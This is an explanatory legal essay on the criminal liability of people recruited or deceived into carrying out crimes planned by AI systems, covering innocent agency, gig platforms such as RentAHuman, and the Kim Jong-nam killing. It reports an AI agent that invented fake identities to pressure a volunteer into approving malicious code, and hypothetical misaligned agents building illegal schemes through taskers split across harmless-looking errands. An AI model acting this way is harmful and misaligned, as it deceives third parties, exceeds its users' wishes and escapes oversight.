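# Criminal responsibility of people recruited or manipulated into acting for an AI

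## How criminal law treats a planner and the person who acts

When one person plans a crime and another carries it out, a court can usually convict both. Long ago, judges developed the rules for deciding who is guilty of what, and they assumed the planner was human. An AI system can now plan a crime, split it into steps and get people to perform them, whether by paying strangers online or by manipulating someone who already talks to it every day. No court can convict the AI, so any criminal responsibility for the harm falls on people, and those who carried out the steps are often the easiest to find.

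A *recruit* is someone who carries out one or more steps of a plan that someone or something else made. The *planner* is the person or AI system that designs the plan and gives out the steps. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses *tasker* for a recruit who takes a single job through an online labor platform such as Fiverr or Upwork. The law on planners and recruits is broadly the same in the United States and England, though the details differ.

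### A planner and a driver

Suppose a jewelry dealer leaves a suitcase of stock with a hotel porter. A woman who wants the jewels hires a driver to ask for the case and bring it to her. An onlooker can't tell whether the driver is a thief or just a courier, because he would carry the case to the car either way.

A person who carries out a criminal act is usually guilty only if he also had the required state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, follows the standard division of most crimes into two elements. The *act* (*actus reus*) is the conduct that the offense forbids, and *mens rea* is the guilty state of mind that it requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. For theft, the act is taking someone else's property, and the mens rea is, roughly, the intent to steal it. Prosecutors must prove both elements, except for a small class of "strict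 liability" offenses that need only the act.

Knowledge here usually means knowledge of the facts, not of the law. A sincere belief that no statute covers the situation does not excuse a driver who knows that the case belongs to a dealer who never agreed to part with it. For some regulatory offenses, such as those in export control, prosecutors may have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Krook suggests that a mistaken belief might protect taskers who think an AI's activity is legal. That seems right if the tasker was wrong about a fact, such as whether the owner had consented, but doubtful if the tasker knew all the facts and merely trusted a chatbot's assurance that the job was lawful.

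If the driver instead knows all the facts and takes the case himself, meaning to steal it, he is the *principal offender*, the person who commits the offense. The woman is his *accomplice* because she encouraged or helped him, and a court can punish her for the theft even though she never touched the case. If she goes in herself while he keeps the engine running, she is the principal offender and he is the accomplice, provided that he meant to help. Under the American rule, as Just Security explains it, he must have done something to further the crime with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and knowing what she planned isn't enough.

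An accomplice's guilt is *derivative*, meaning it depends on someone else having committed an offense. If there was no theft, nobody can be an accomplice to theft. *Conspiracy*, by contrast, is the offense of agreeing with another person to commit a crime. The woman and the driver are guilty of it once they have agreed, though many American statutes also require some small step toward carrying out the plan. The police could arrest them both before anyone entered the hotel.

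Suppose instead that the woman has told the driver the case is hers, and he believes her. He performs the act of theft but lacks the mens rea, so he is not guilty of theft. She can't be his accomplice, because an accomplice's guilt derives from another person's offense and he has committed none. Courts have long treated her as the principal offender, acting through an *innocent agent*. An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to perform a criminal act and who lacks the required mens rea. Many American states took their version of this rule from the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* makes a person accountable for conduct if they have the culpability that the offense requires and cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct.

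### Missing elements and excuses

The driver who believed the case was the woman's denies that he had the mens rea, which is an element of the offense. A driver who knew it was theft, but went ahead because the woman had threatened to kill his son, admits both the act and the mens rea. He offers an *excuse*, a ground for not blaming a person for an act that remains wrong. His excuse is *duress*, the defense that a person offended because of a threat of death or serious injury. Insanity is also an excuse.

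The difference affects what a recruit has to prove. Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, so a driver who denies knowing about the theft must be acquitted if the jury is unsure whether he knew. A defendant who pleads an excuse has to produce at least some evidence for it, and in some courts has to prove it. Judges and legislators have also deliberately kept the conditions for excuses narrow. In most places, a driver who gave in to a threat to reveal his affair would have no defense of duress, even though the pressure on him was real.

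If a woman plans a theft and gets a driver to carry it out, her liability depends little on which defence he raises. The official comment on Guam's innocent-agent statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Guilt Established by Causing or Aiding Innocent Party*, cites a California provision that covers young children, people who are mentally ill or drunk, and people who act under duress. So she can commit theft through a driver who knew what he was doing, if she terrified him into it.

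### Why an AI is not a party

If an AI had done what the woman did, nobody could be prosecuted in her place. Krook gives three reasons why an AI cannot count as an accomplice under current law: it is not a legal person, it cannot "act" in the legal sense, and it has no guilty mind.

A *legal person* has rights and duties, and others can sue it and, in many countries, prosecute it. It need not be human. A company is a legal person, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for crimes its employees had committed on its behalf, in a case that Just Security recounts. AI systems have no such status in American or English law. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes an odd result for workers, which is that when a person accepts a job posted by an AI, the AI can't be the other party to the contract, and it is unclear who is. *AI and the Law* (2025),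 a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, considers whether to give AI systems legal personality. It warns of "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). The commission made no proposals for reform.

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) surveys the scholarship and finds that the dominant position among international lawyers is also that responsibility stays with the humans who develop, deploy or operate a system, and that the system itself is a tool.

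The usual authority in American private law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by an association of judges, practitioners and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under a comment to section 1.04, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology advances, and that the drafters cited only one article in support. Other scholars had already argued, to the contrary, that when someone uses a computer just as they would use a human assistant, courts should treat the computer as they would treat the assistant. One compromise Kolt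 describes treats agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying the doctrine grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

### Two doctrines that share a word

The Restatement's position is not a rule about crime, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Kolt quotes the English judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'", and the word is still misused today.

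Agency in the Restatement's sense is a doctrine of civil law about who is bound by whose acts. It arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the Restatement's introduction on the result: the agent gains a power to affect the principal's legal relations. If the woman authorizes the driver to rent a van in her name, she owes the rental company its money. ("Principal" here means the person who gives the authority, and has nothing to do with the principal offender.)

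Innocent agency in criminal law needs no consent and confers no power on anybody. The driver who fetched the case in good faith never agreed to steal for the woman. A child of six can be an innocent agent, and so can a stranger who doesn't know the planner exists. A contract killer agrees to act for someone else, but he is not an innocent agent, because he knows what he is doing. The word "instrumentality" also varies in meaning. In the Restatement, the program is the "instrumentality" of its user, whereas in *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a textbook chapter, the "innocent instrumentality" is the deceived person. Engineers use "agent" in a further sense when they call a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision an "AI agent".

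Whether an AI can be a principal or an agent in civil law affects who must pay the driver, but has almost no bearing on whether the driver is guilty of theft. Desai and Riedl think that applying agency law directly to AI systems is a mistake, and Kolt uses its concepts to analyze problems without claiming that agency law governs them. Even if American courts one day accepted AI systems as civil agents, the criminal law that applies to recruits would not change.

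### Where the hard cases are

A recruit who personally commits the whole offense, with the mens rea it requires, is guilty no matter who or what asked. For example, a driver who knowingly steals the suitcase for a chatbot is guilty of theft, just as he would be if the theft were his own idea. This is because criminal liability rests first on conduct, and in most instances on the accused's own conduct, according to the official commentary on Hawaii's version of the Model Penal Code. Krook reaches the same result under English law, where a person can be guilty as a principal offender even if no court could convict whoever set the task.

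The difficulties begin when recruits lack knowledge, have an excuse, or supply only part of the crime. The first two situations raise much the same questions with an AI planner as with a human one. In the third, the AI's lack of legal personhood causes the most trouble. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. Suppose an AI breaks into the hotel's computer system and has the suitcase sent to a storage locker, and the driver's only job is to rent the locker, which he does knowing the whole plan. If a human hacker had diverted the case, the driver would be an accomplice to theft. If the AI acted on its own, there may be no thief, and so no offense from which the driver's guilt can derive. He also hasn't conspired, on the ordinary definition, because he didn't agree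 on the plan with another person. It would be hard to argue that he used the AI as his tool, since he didn't direct it. Prosecutors would have to look for an offense that he committed by himself.

Recruits also differ in how they came to act. The table continues the example of the driver and the suitcase. Its categories overlap, and a recruit who starts a job unaware may well be suspicious by the end.

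| Recruit | The driver's position | What a court has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Takes the job as an ordinary errand; nobody mentions a crime | Whether he lacked the knowledge that the offense requires |
| Suspicious | Thinks the case is probably stolen and takes care not to ask | Whether this is *willful blindness*: deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, which may count as knowledge |
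| Deceived | Believes the planner's lie that the case is hers | What exactly he believed, and whether it would have made the act innocent |
| Manipulated | Comes to believe, after weeks of conversation, that he must take the jewels to save someone | Whether he still had mens rea, and whether any existing excuse, such as insanity, fits |
| Threatened | Knows it is theft but fears for his son's life | Whether the threat meets the conditions of duress |
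| Obedient | Follows the orders of a caller who claims to be a police officer | Whether he thought the order lawful, and whether *superior orders*, the plea that one acted on the command of a person in authority, helps him |
| Tempted | Refuses twice, then accepts when the fee triples | Whether state agents induced him, which may be *entrapment* and bar conviction |
| Willing | Knows the plan and wants the money | Only his role: principal offender, accomplice or conspirator |

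The manipulated recruit is the hardest to fit into the existing categories, because he may not be mistaken about the facts of the theft and nobody has threatened him. The tempted recruit's legal position is clearer but worse. The entrapment defense applies to inducement by the state, so a driver who gives in to a private planner's offers cannot use it, however persistent the planner was.

### A criminal user, or no criminal at all

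An AI that assigns the steps of a crime may be doing what its user wants. Krook calls this the "criminal user" case and regards it as legally straightforward. A user who tells an AI to organize a bank robbery has the intent and is guilty whether the AI, a tasker or the user performs the last step. Just Security agrees that the AI's help leaves the analysis of a user's guilt essentially unchanged. American policy also focuses on the user. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal purposes. The order relies on existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and adds no offense for the AI's role.

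The AI may also act against its user's wishes, or go well beyond them. In Krook's example, a user asks an AI to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find it has built an illegal pyramid scheme, using taskers to set up the company and organize its meetings. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, though under artificial conditions, according to *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a hacking exercise with safety filters off and open internet access, an AI agent invented online identities without being instructed to. It used them to press a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

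Krook concludes that the user, the AI and the developer are not liable for the pyramid scheme, and that the tasker's liability depends on what the tasker knew. That conclusion may be premature for the user and the developer, because some offenses require only recklessness. A user who saw the scheme developing and let it continue could be guilty of one of those. But if the user didn't know about the scheme, the tasker may be the only person prosecutors can charge.

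Coco describes a similar distinction between crimes that people commit *with* AI and crimes committed *by* AI. Some scholars call the latter "hard AI crime" when no one can trace responsibility back to any person's wrongful act. This is less likely when an AI needs people to act for it, because each knowing recruit has a guilty mind. But the recruit's liability then depends on whether a person directed the AI to commit the crime, which the recruit usually cannot see. The driver who knowingly rents the locker is an accomplice to theft if a human user told the AI to get the jewels. If the AI arrived at the theft by itself, he may be guilty of very little, although he did the same thing for the same fee and read the same messages.

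## RentAHuman and crimes split into harmless-looking errands

The driver who rents the locker can't see whether a person or an AI planned the theft. People who find work on RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents hire humans for jobs in the physical world, are in much the same position. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on February 1, 2026. Most of the jobs are small and some are odd. The examples in the JURIST commentary include checking that a shop exists at its stated address, and finding and watering a tree that looks thirsty.

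Once a developer connects an AI agent to the site, the agent can search profiles by location and hourly rate and message someone, or post a *bounty*, an open listing that people apply to. Customers can choose the worker themselves or leave that to the agent, according to RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*. The site holds the fee in escrow, keeping the customer's money until the customer approves proof of the work, often a photo. If the agent gives that approval, no person on the customer's side needs to look at the job at any stage. A security audit, ClawHub's *rentahuman.ai*, found that an add-on for agents covers hiring, escrow and payment but gives too little guidance on when a human should confirm a step.

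RentAHuman's homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. This is the company's own figure, and it is a poor measure of how much work people do there. Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could find only 83 profiles in launch week, when the site advertised 73,000. By March, Becher reports, about 590,000 workers were competing for 11,300 open listings, and Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500.

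The site has few entry rules. Anyone can list themselves for free, and a verified account costs $9.99 a month. The company excludes some countries. When the JURIST commentator signed up from Iran, they received a reply that bounties were not available there. The company can probably read few listings before they go up, since Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a startup investor's profile of the company, lists a team of three.

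### The first 303 listings

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first systematic count of what customers wanted done. On February 20, 2026, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings, the oldest about two weeks old. According to the site's records, customers had posted 204 of them through the ordinary web page. The other 99 (32.7%) had come through *programmatic channels*, which are connections built for software rather than people.

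Two researchers then read every listing separately and marked whether it looked like a security threat. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, they marked the listing as harmless. They sorted the suspect listings into six classes of abuse, with a kappa of 0.81. Twelve listings were for reconnaissance or verification, eight for creating accounts for fraud, five for manipulating social media, five for abusing referral bonuses, four for posing as someone else at work, and one for getting past a login check.

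Excluding two joke listings priced at around $1 million, the median price across all listings, harmless ones included, was $25. The study's summary wrongly presents this as the median price per worker for abuse. Within the abusive classes, the medians ranged from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 for the login job and $60 an hour for posing as someone else. Reconnaissance typically paid $10.

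Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for signs such as suspicious keywords or a very low fee offered to a large number of workers. RentAHuman appeared to have no such screening at the time. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the listings had been labeled and tested them on those same listings, so it's unknown how well the rules would work on new ones. They also count 51 of the flagged listings as abuse, but their six classes hold only 35, and they don't explain where the other 16 belong.

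Even a label that both coders agreed on can be hard to interpret. Krook reproduces a listing in which an AI agent sought someone to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club at exactly 7:30 pm with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what is almost certainly the same listing, which both coders had marked as security-relevant. A kidnapper might well want a stranger to meet a particular man at an exact place and time, but David might also just have wanted a drink. An automated system posted seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings, which were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours.

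The study therefore counts suspicious-looking jobs, not crimes. Customers had formally filled under 1% of the places on offer, although some people may have done the work anyway. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, sent proof, and never got a reply or any money. A tasker who broke the law in the same way would be just as guilty without being paid.

The most important finding for taskers is that the field giving the type of customer read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Two of the others read "other" and one read "founder". A tasker who checked the field to learn whether a person or an AI was behind a job would almost always have seen "human", whether or not that was true.

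Some of those 99 labels may have been accurate, because use of a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI was acting on its own. A person can post through one too, and heise online's *Rent a human* notes that both humans and AI agents write the requests. Becher cites a *Wired* journalist who found that startup founders were closely directing supposedly autonomous bots. One account in the study posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is good evidence that it used software but does not show who came up with the jobs. A program can also operate a web browser, so some of the 204 web listings may have come from AI.

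All these figures also come from one snapshot of a new site. More than half the listings dated from launch week, when many customers were presumably trying it out. People were taking dubious jobs from strangers online long before AI could offer them. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts.

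### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook asks who would be guilty if jobs like these turned out to be parts of a crime. The paper covers five scenarios: the AI goes beyond its instructions, the user sets out to commit a crime, the user is anonymous, several users give the instructions together, and AI agents pass instructions to further agents that hire the taskers. For each, Krook considers the user, the AI, the developer and the tasker, mainly under English law, which makes 20 outcomes.

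| Scenario | User liable? | AI liable? | Developer liable? | Tasker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several AI agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

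Krook counts one outcome in which a party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Krook concludes that the law needs reform, including strict liability for some users and taskers. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats the count under the heading "A tally of liability gaps".

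The count of nine is a poor measure of the gap. Krook's own tables contain eight "no" results and three versions of "unlikely", so the nine must include one of the unlikely results. Five of the eight "no" results are for the AI, so they count the same legal fact five times. That fact doesn't protect a person who uses an AI to commit a crime. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a US federal appeals court ruling that an AI agent can't violate the federal hacking law, but that the person using it might. When someone deliberately uses an AI, it is more like a tool than a party that escapes liability.

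The "no" for the unknown user is a different sort of mistake. Someone who hides their identity and tells an AI to organize a robbery is guilty of a crime, but the police can't find them or prove what they intended. The only real gap in criminal responsibility, at least for offenses that require intent, involves the user and the developer of a misaligned agent, because neither of them wanted the crime.

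The totals also depend on which scenarios Krook chose. Only one of the five has a single, identifiable user who plainly wants a crime committed. If Krook had split that scenario in two, with one user who defeats the AI's safeguards and another who finds a model without any, the number of clear convictions would have doubled. The totals also don't reflect how often each scenario is likely to happen.

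Krook's legal analysis also contains an error, although correcting it makes Krook's gap slightly wider. Krook says that a user who asks for one crime and gets a more serious one of the same kind is liable if they foresaw the more serious crime as a possibility. That rule comes from *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, and the English courts abandoned it in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that a person intended to help with the further crime, so some users whom Krook would convict might be acquitted of it.

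A victim will mostly care whether anybody can be convicted, which is easier to see by reading the table one scenario at a time. The tasker may be liable in all five scenarios, depending on what the tasker knew, so the law never rules out a conviction from the start. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the tasker responsible.

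### Three errands about one person

The JURIST commentary gives an example in which knowledge is very hard to establish. Someone wants to learn where a person goes every day without being seen nearby, so they tell an AI agent to find out everything it can about the person's daily routine. The agent splits the work into errands for different taskers. One confirms what time someone leaves a certain building each morning, another photographs an address that the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked outside another address at night. None of the taskers knows about the others, and only the agent and its user can combine the results.

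The obvious offense is stalking, which in England the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 defines as harassing someone through acts such as following, watching or spying on them. The acts must form a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. The defendant must also have known that the conduct amounted to harassment, or have had information that would lead a reasonable person to think so. American stalking laws vary by state but usually also require repeated acts directed at a particular person and some guilty state of mind.

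The tasker who photographs the afternoon address takes one picture of a building, which is normally lawful from the street. He knows the address and the fee but may not know that the job concerns any particular person, and no offense fits what he does. The tasker who notes the car is in almost the same position. Her errand might seem a little strange because it happens at night, but a lender looking for a car to repossess could ask for the same thing, and she goes there only once.

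The morning job differs from the other errands, although the commentary describes them all as harmless-looking. To find out when somebody leaves "each morning", a tasker probably has to go back several times and watch for the same person, which could be a course of conduct even if he never does another job. Whether he ought to have known that it was harassment depends on what was in the listing. If it described a survey of when the building gets busy, he has a good answer. If it included a woman's photograph and no explanation, a jury might well think that a reasonable person would have realised it was harassment. He might still argue that she never noticed him and so was never harassed, since harassment usually involves alarm or distress.

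The user who wanted the information is in much more legal trouble than any of the people who ran the errands. The 1997 Act treats a person's conduct as also that of anyone who procured it, so the user can be responsible for all three errands without going near the target. The commentary raises the question of whom a prosecutor could point to if something went wrong. In its example the answer is the user, provided the police can find them. The question is much harder to answer if no person wanted the target watched and the AI came up with the idea while pursuing some other goal.

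### How much a helper must know

A tasker whose own conduct is lawful might still be guilty as an accomplice to what the user does. Krook quotes the standard English test from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), where Lord Goddard held that a helper must at least "know the essential matters which constitute the principal offence". The case was about solicitors who handled the sale of a house for which the builder was secretly charging more than the law allowed. Two of them knew nothing of the extra payment and were not guilty. A third found out about it and accepted an explanation that seemed to make it lawful, but he was guilty because he knew the facts and his mistake was about the law.

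A person can know the "essential matters" of a crime without knowing every detail. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the defendant drove ahead of a group of paramilitaries to show them the way to a country pub, which they then attacked with a bomb. He knew they were planning an attack, but said he didn't know what form it would take. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, upheld his conviction because the bombing was one of the crimes he expected them to choose from.

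By these standards, the tasker with the camera is not an accomplice to stalking, or to a burglary or assault that the user commits later. He was hired to take a photograph and doesn't know the essential matter, which is that someone is tracking a person. Unlike Maxwell, he doesn't have a range of crimes in mind.

Suppose he now takes the other errands as well. If he watches the door in the mornings and photographs the other address a week later, with nothing to connect the two, his position as a possible accomplice is the same as before, because he has done more for the planner without learning more about the plan. His position changes when he sees the connection, perhaps because the woman he watched in the mornings walks out of the building he is photographing. He now knows that somebody is paying to have her movements recorded.

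He is probably not guilty of anything if he stops as soon as he sees the connection, but if he carries on, he may be guilty of stalking in his own right. He has watched the same person on several occasions, and a reasonable person who knew what he knows would probably think that it amounted to harassment. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that a human was behind the listings, because a tasker who does all the watching himself can be the stalker rather than an accomplice to one, which an AI can't be. He could still say that he took the customer for a private detective or a process server, who do much the same work lawfully, and the 1997 Act allows a defense for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances.

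A worker who knows that someone is tracking a woman is not automatically an accomplice to whatever happens to her next. If the user burgles her house, the worker's liability under *Maxwell* depends on whether burglary was among the crimes he had in mind when he helped. Three errands about her routine might not make him think of burglary. A fourth, to find out which nights the house is empty, would make burglary the natural explanation, and one to find out whether she is alone after dark would suggest a worse crime. If he takes both jobs with those crimes in mind and intends his reports to help, an English court could convict him of whichever of them the user commits. If he suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, a court may treat him as having known, under the doctrine of willful blindness.

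An American prosecutor would have a harder time with the burglary, because an accomplice must usually want the crime to succeed. A tasker who knows the plan but cares only about his fee may not meet that test. The stalking charge avoids this problem because it rests on what he did himself, not on his attitude to someone else's crime.

Taskers could recognize some criminal plans sooner than others. Krook gives the example of a terrorist attack in which separate taskers buy fertilizer, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal and unremarkable on its own. A tasker who received the fertilizer, the backpack and the tickets together would have reason for alarm much earlier than one learning a stranger's routine, since there are few innocent reasons for wanting all three.

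A planner that doesn't want its helpers to understand the plan therefore has good reason to use a new tasker for every errand. For a human planner, finding and briefing three strangers means extra work and risk. On RentAHuman, using more people adds almost nothing to the cost. Reconnaissance jobs typically paid $10, so the three errands come to $30 whether one person does them or three. The JURIST commentary adds that a machine can generate hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. The seven screening rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tested would probably also miss these errands, because the rules check each listing separately and no single listing mentions anything illegal.

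## The killing of Kim Jong-nam and people deceived about what they are doing

A planner can hide a crime from recruits by giving each errand to a different stranger, but one who lies well doesn't need to split the plan up, because a deceived recruit can carry out the whole crime without knowing that it is one. Two women said they were deceived in this way at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on February 13, 2017. At about nine in the morning, they walked up to Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader, and wiped a liquid over his face. It was VX, a nerve agent banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he died before reaching a hospital.

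Siti Aisyah, 25, was an Indonesian masseuse working in the city. Doan Thi Huong, 28, was a Vietnamese former waitress who wanted to act. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. No court reached a final verdict on whether that was true.

### The rehearsals

According to the women's lawyers, a man calling himself Li recruited Doan in Hanoi in December 2016, and a scout working for the North Koreans found Aisyah a few weeks later. Separate teams posing as Japanese or Chinese managed the two women. The prank was to go up to a stranger, put a hand on his face or kiss his cheek, apologize and run away. Doan did this four times and Aisyah at least ten. Aisyah's handlers also flew her to Phnom Penh to do it, offering her $200. The men promised $100 for the airport job, then disappeared without paying. According to the defense, one of them had told Aisyah that a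 fat, bald actor with a black bag would take part.

Doan's lawyers had evidence for some of this. A friend who ran a bar in Hanoi told Vietnamese police that she had heard Li describe the job to Doan as making prank videos at the airport. Security footage recorded at Hanoi's airport eleven days before the killing showed Doan coming up behind a Vietnamese official and putting her arms around his neck.

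The police saw the rehearsals as training. Nine days after the killing, Malaysia's police chief said that the women had practiced the attack at two places in central Kuala Lumpur and apparently knew that the liquid was poisonous. The rehearsals can't settle what the women believed, because they would have needed practice even if they had been deceived. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would pay a knowing assassin to perform harmless versions of the attack on strangers in three countries.

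### The case against the women

Prosecutors charged both women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia. They had to show that the women meant to kill, and they relied heavily on the airport's security footage. In August 2018, after the prosecution had presented its evidence, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that the women had a case to answer, which in Malaysia means that the evidence is enough for a conviction unless the defense rebuts it.

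According to Ng's *Women's Trial in Kim Jong Nam Killing Heads to Defense Phase* (2018), the judge inferred that the women intended to kill Kim because they aimed at his eyes, where the poison would enter faster, and rushed to separate toilets afterward. He thought they looked worried before they washed their hands and relaxed once they had. He also noted that there was no hidden film crew and that nobody told the victim it was a joke. Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) reports that he also found that the women shared a common intention with four North Korean men.

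All these facts have innocent explanations. If the men told the women where to rub the liquid, aiming at the eyes is evidence only of what the men knew. People who have handled an unfamiliar liquid often want to wash their hands. The missing film crew is stronger evidence that the women knew, but on the defense account they had also run off after the earlier pranks. One of Doan's lawyers pointed out that she seemed to touch her hair on the way to the toilet, which someone who knew she had nerve agent on her hands would be unlikely to do. Two days later she went back to the airport, where police arrested her.

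The judge said, "The onus is on the accused to explain their conduct." At that stage the defense needed only to raise a reasonable doubt, but it had to do so without the men who had instructed the women.

On March 11, 2019, before either woman had testified, prosecutors abruptly withdrew the charge against Aisyah. The court discharged her without acquitting her, so prosecutors could in principle charge her again, and she flew home that evening. Malaysia's attorney general later confirmed that he had acted at the Indonesian government's request. He refused Vietnam's request to do the same for Doan, although the judge had found that both women had a case to answer.

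On April 1 prosecutors offered Doan a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years, and she pleaded guilty. BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019) reports that the judge called her "a very lucky person" and sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. With the usual one-third reduction, she left prison on May 3. She had spent more than 26 months in custody, and Aisyah just under 25. The four men had flown out on the morning of the killing and returned to North Korea, where Interpol's notices had no effect.

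Doan's plea is hard to reconcile with her defense. The new charge was that she had intentionally injured Kim with VX, yet her lawyers still maintained that she hadn't known what the liquid was. Someone who thought it was harmless would not have intended any injury. But a plea that gets a defendant out of prison within weeks is weak evidence of what she knew, and prosecutors gave no immediate reason for accepting the plea.

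### How guilt passes to the planner

If the women were telling the truth, they were innocent agents. The men would then be guilty of murder even though, as the judge put it, they had "not lifted a finger" on Kim.

The idea is more than four centuries old. In the 1570s an Englishman named John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry someone else. His friend Alexander Archer advised poison and bought it, and Saunders gave it to his wife in a roasted apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their three-year-old daughter, Eleanor. Saunders protested that apples were bad for small children, but he watched Eleanor eat it because he was afraid of giving himself away. His wife recovered, but Eleanor died.

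The judges held that Saunders was guilty of murder and that his wife, "because ignorant, is not guilty". She had unknowingly given the child the poison, whereas he had known about it, had meant to kill, and had set events in motion. Crofts, in *The Poisoned Apple of Malice*, quotes a further reason from the law report, that "if such death should not be punished in him, it would go unpunished". Archer was not an accessory to the child's murder because he had helped only with the plan to kill the wife. The case is an untidy example of innocent agency because Saunders never meant his wife to pass the apple on. The judges also had to accept that an intention to kill one person would suffice for the killing of another, a rule now known as *transferred malice*.

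In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975), the planner, Leak, intended what Cogan did. Leak came home from drinking with Cogan, told his wife that she was going to have sex with Cogan, and watched while he did so. She sobbed throughout, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*. Cogan said he had thought she consented. The jury found that any such belief was unreasonable and convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. Shortly before the appeal, the House of Lords decided in another case that an honest belief in consent was a defense to rape even if unreasonable, so the Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction.

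The court upheld Leak's conviction, saying that "L was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose" (*Regina v Cogan and Another*). The judges gave two alternative grounds. The first was that Leak had committed the rape himself, through Cogan. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought this distorted the English language, because Cogan had performed the act. The second was that Leak was an accomplice who had procured the act. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that an accomplice's guilt derives from someone else's offense, since Cogan had committed none.

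Treating Leak as the rapist raised a further problem, because English law at the time did not allow a court to convict a husband of raping a wife he lived with. *11.3 Innocent agency*, from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, explains that the country's federal criminal code, by contrast, makes a planner liable for an innocent agent's conduct only if it would have been an offense had the planner done it.

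Pennsylvania's rule on innocent agents comes from section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*. The section requires only that the planner had the required culpability and caused an innocent person to act. The women's account of the Kuala Lumpur killing differs from the judge's only in what the women knew. On the women's account, the men wanted Kim dead and tricked two people who knew nothing about the poison into putting it on his face, so the men committed murder. If all six shared an intention, as the judge thought, they were all murderers.

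### What the lie was about

A lie about what the act is can remove a recruit's guilt. If Doan thought the liquid was harmless, she didn't intend to kill or injure anyone, and she was not guilty of murder even if a more careful person would have asked questions. Her mistake only had to be honest. Whether it was reasonable still matters as evidence, because a jury is less likely to believe a claim to have held an absurd belief. It also matters for offenses that a person can commit through carelessness. In England, an unreasonable belief in consent is no longer a defense to rape, so a jury that made the same findings about Cogan today would have to convict him.

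A deceived recruit also remains responsible for whatever she thought she was doing. Wiping even a harmless liquid on a stranger's face without permission is a minor assault. Aisyah may have had a defence to that too, if she thought the man was an actor who had agreed to it.

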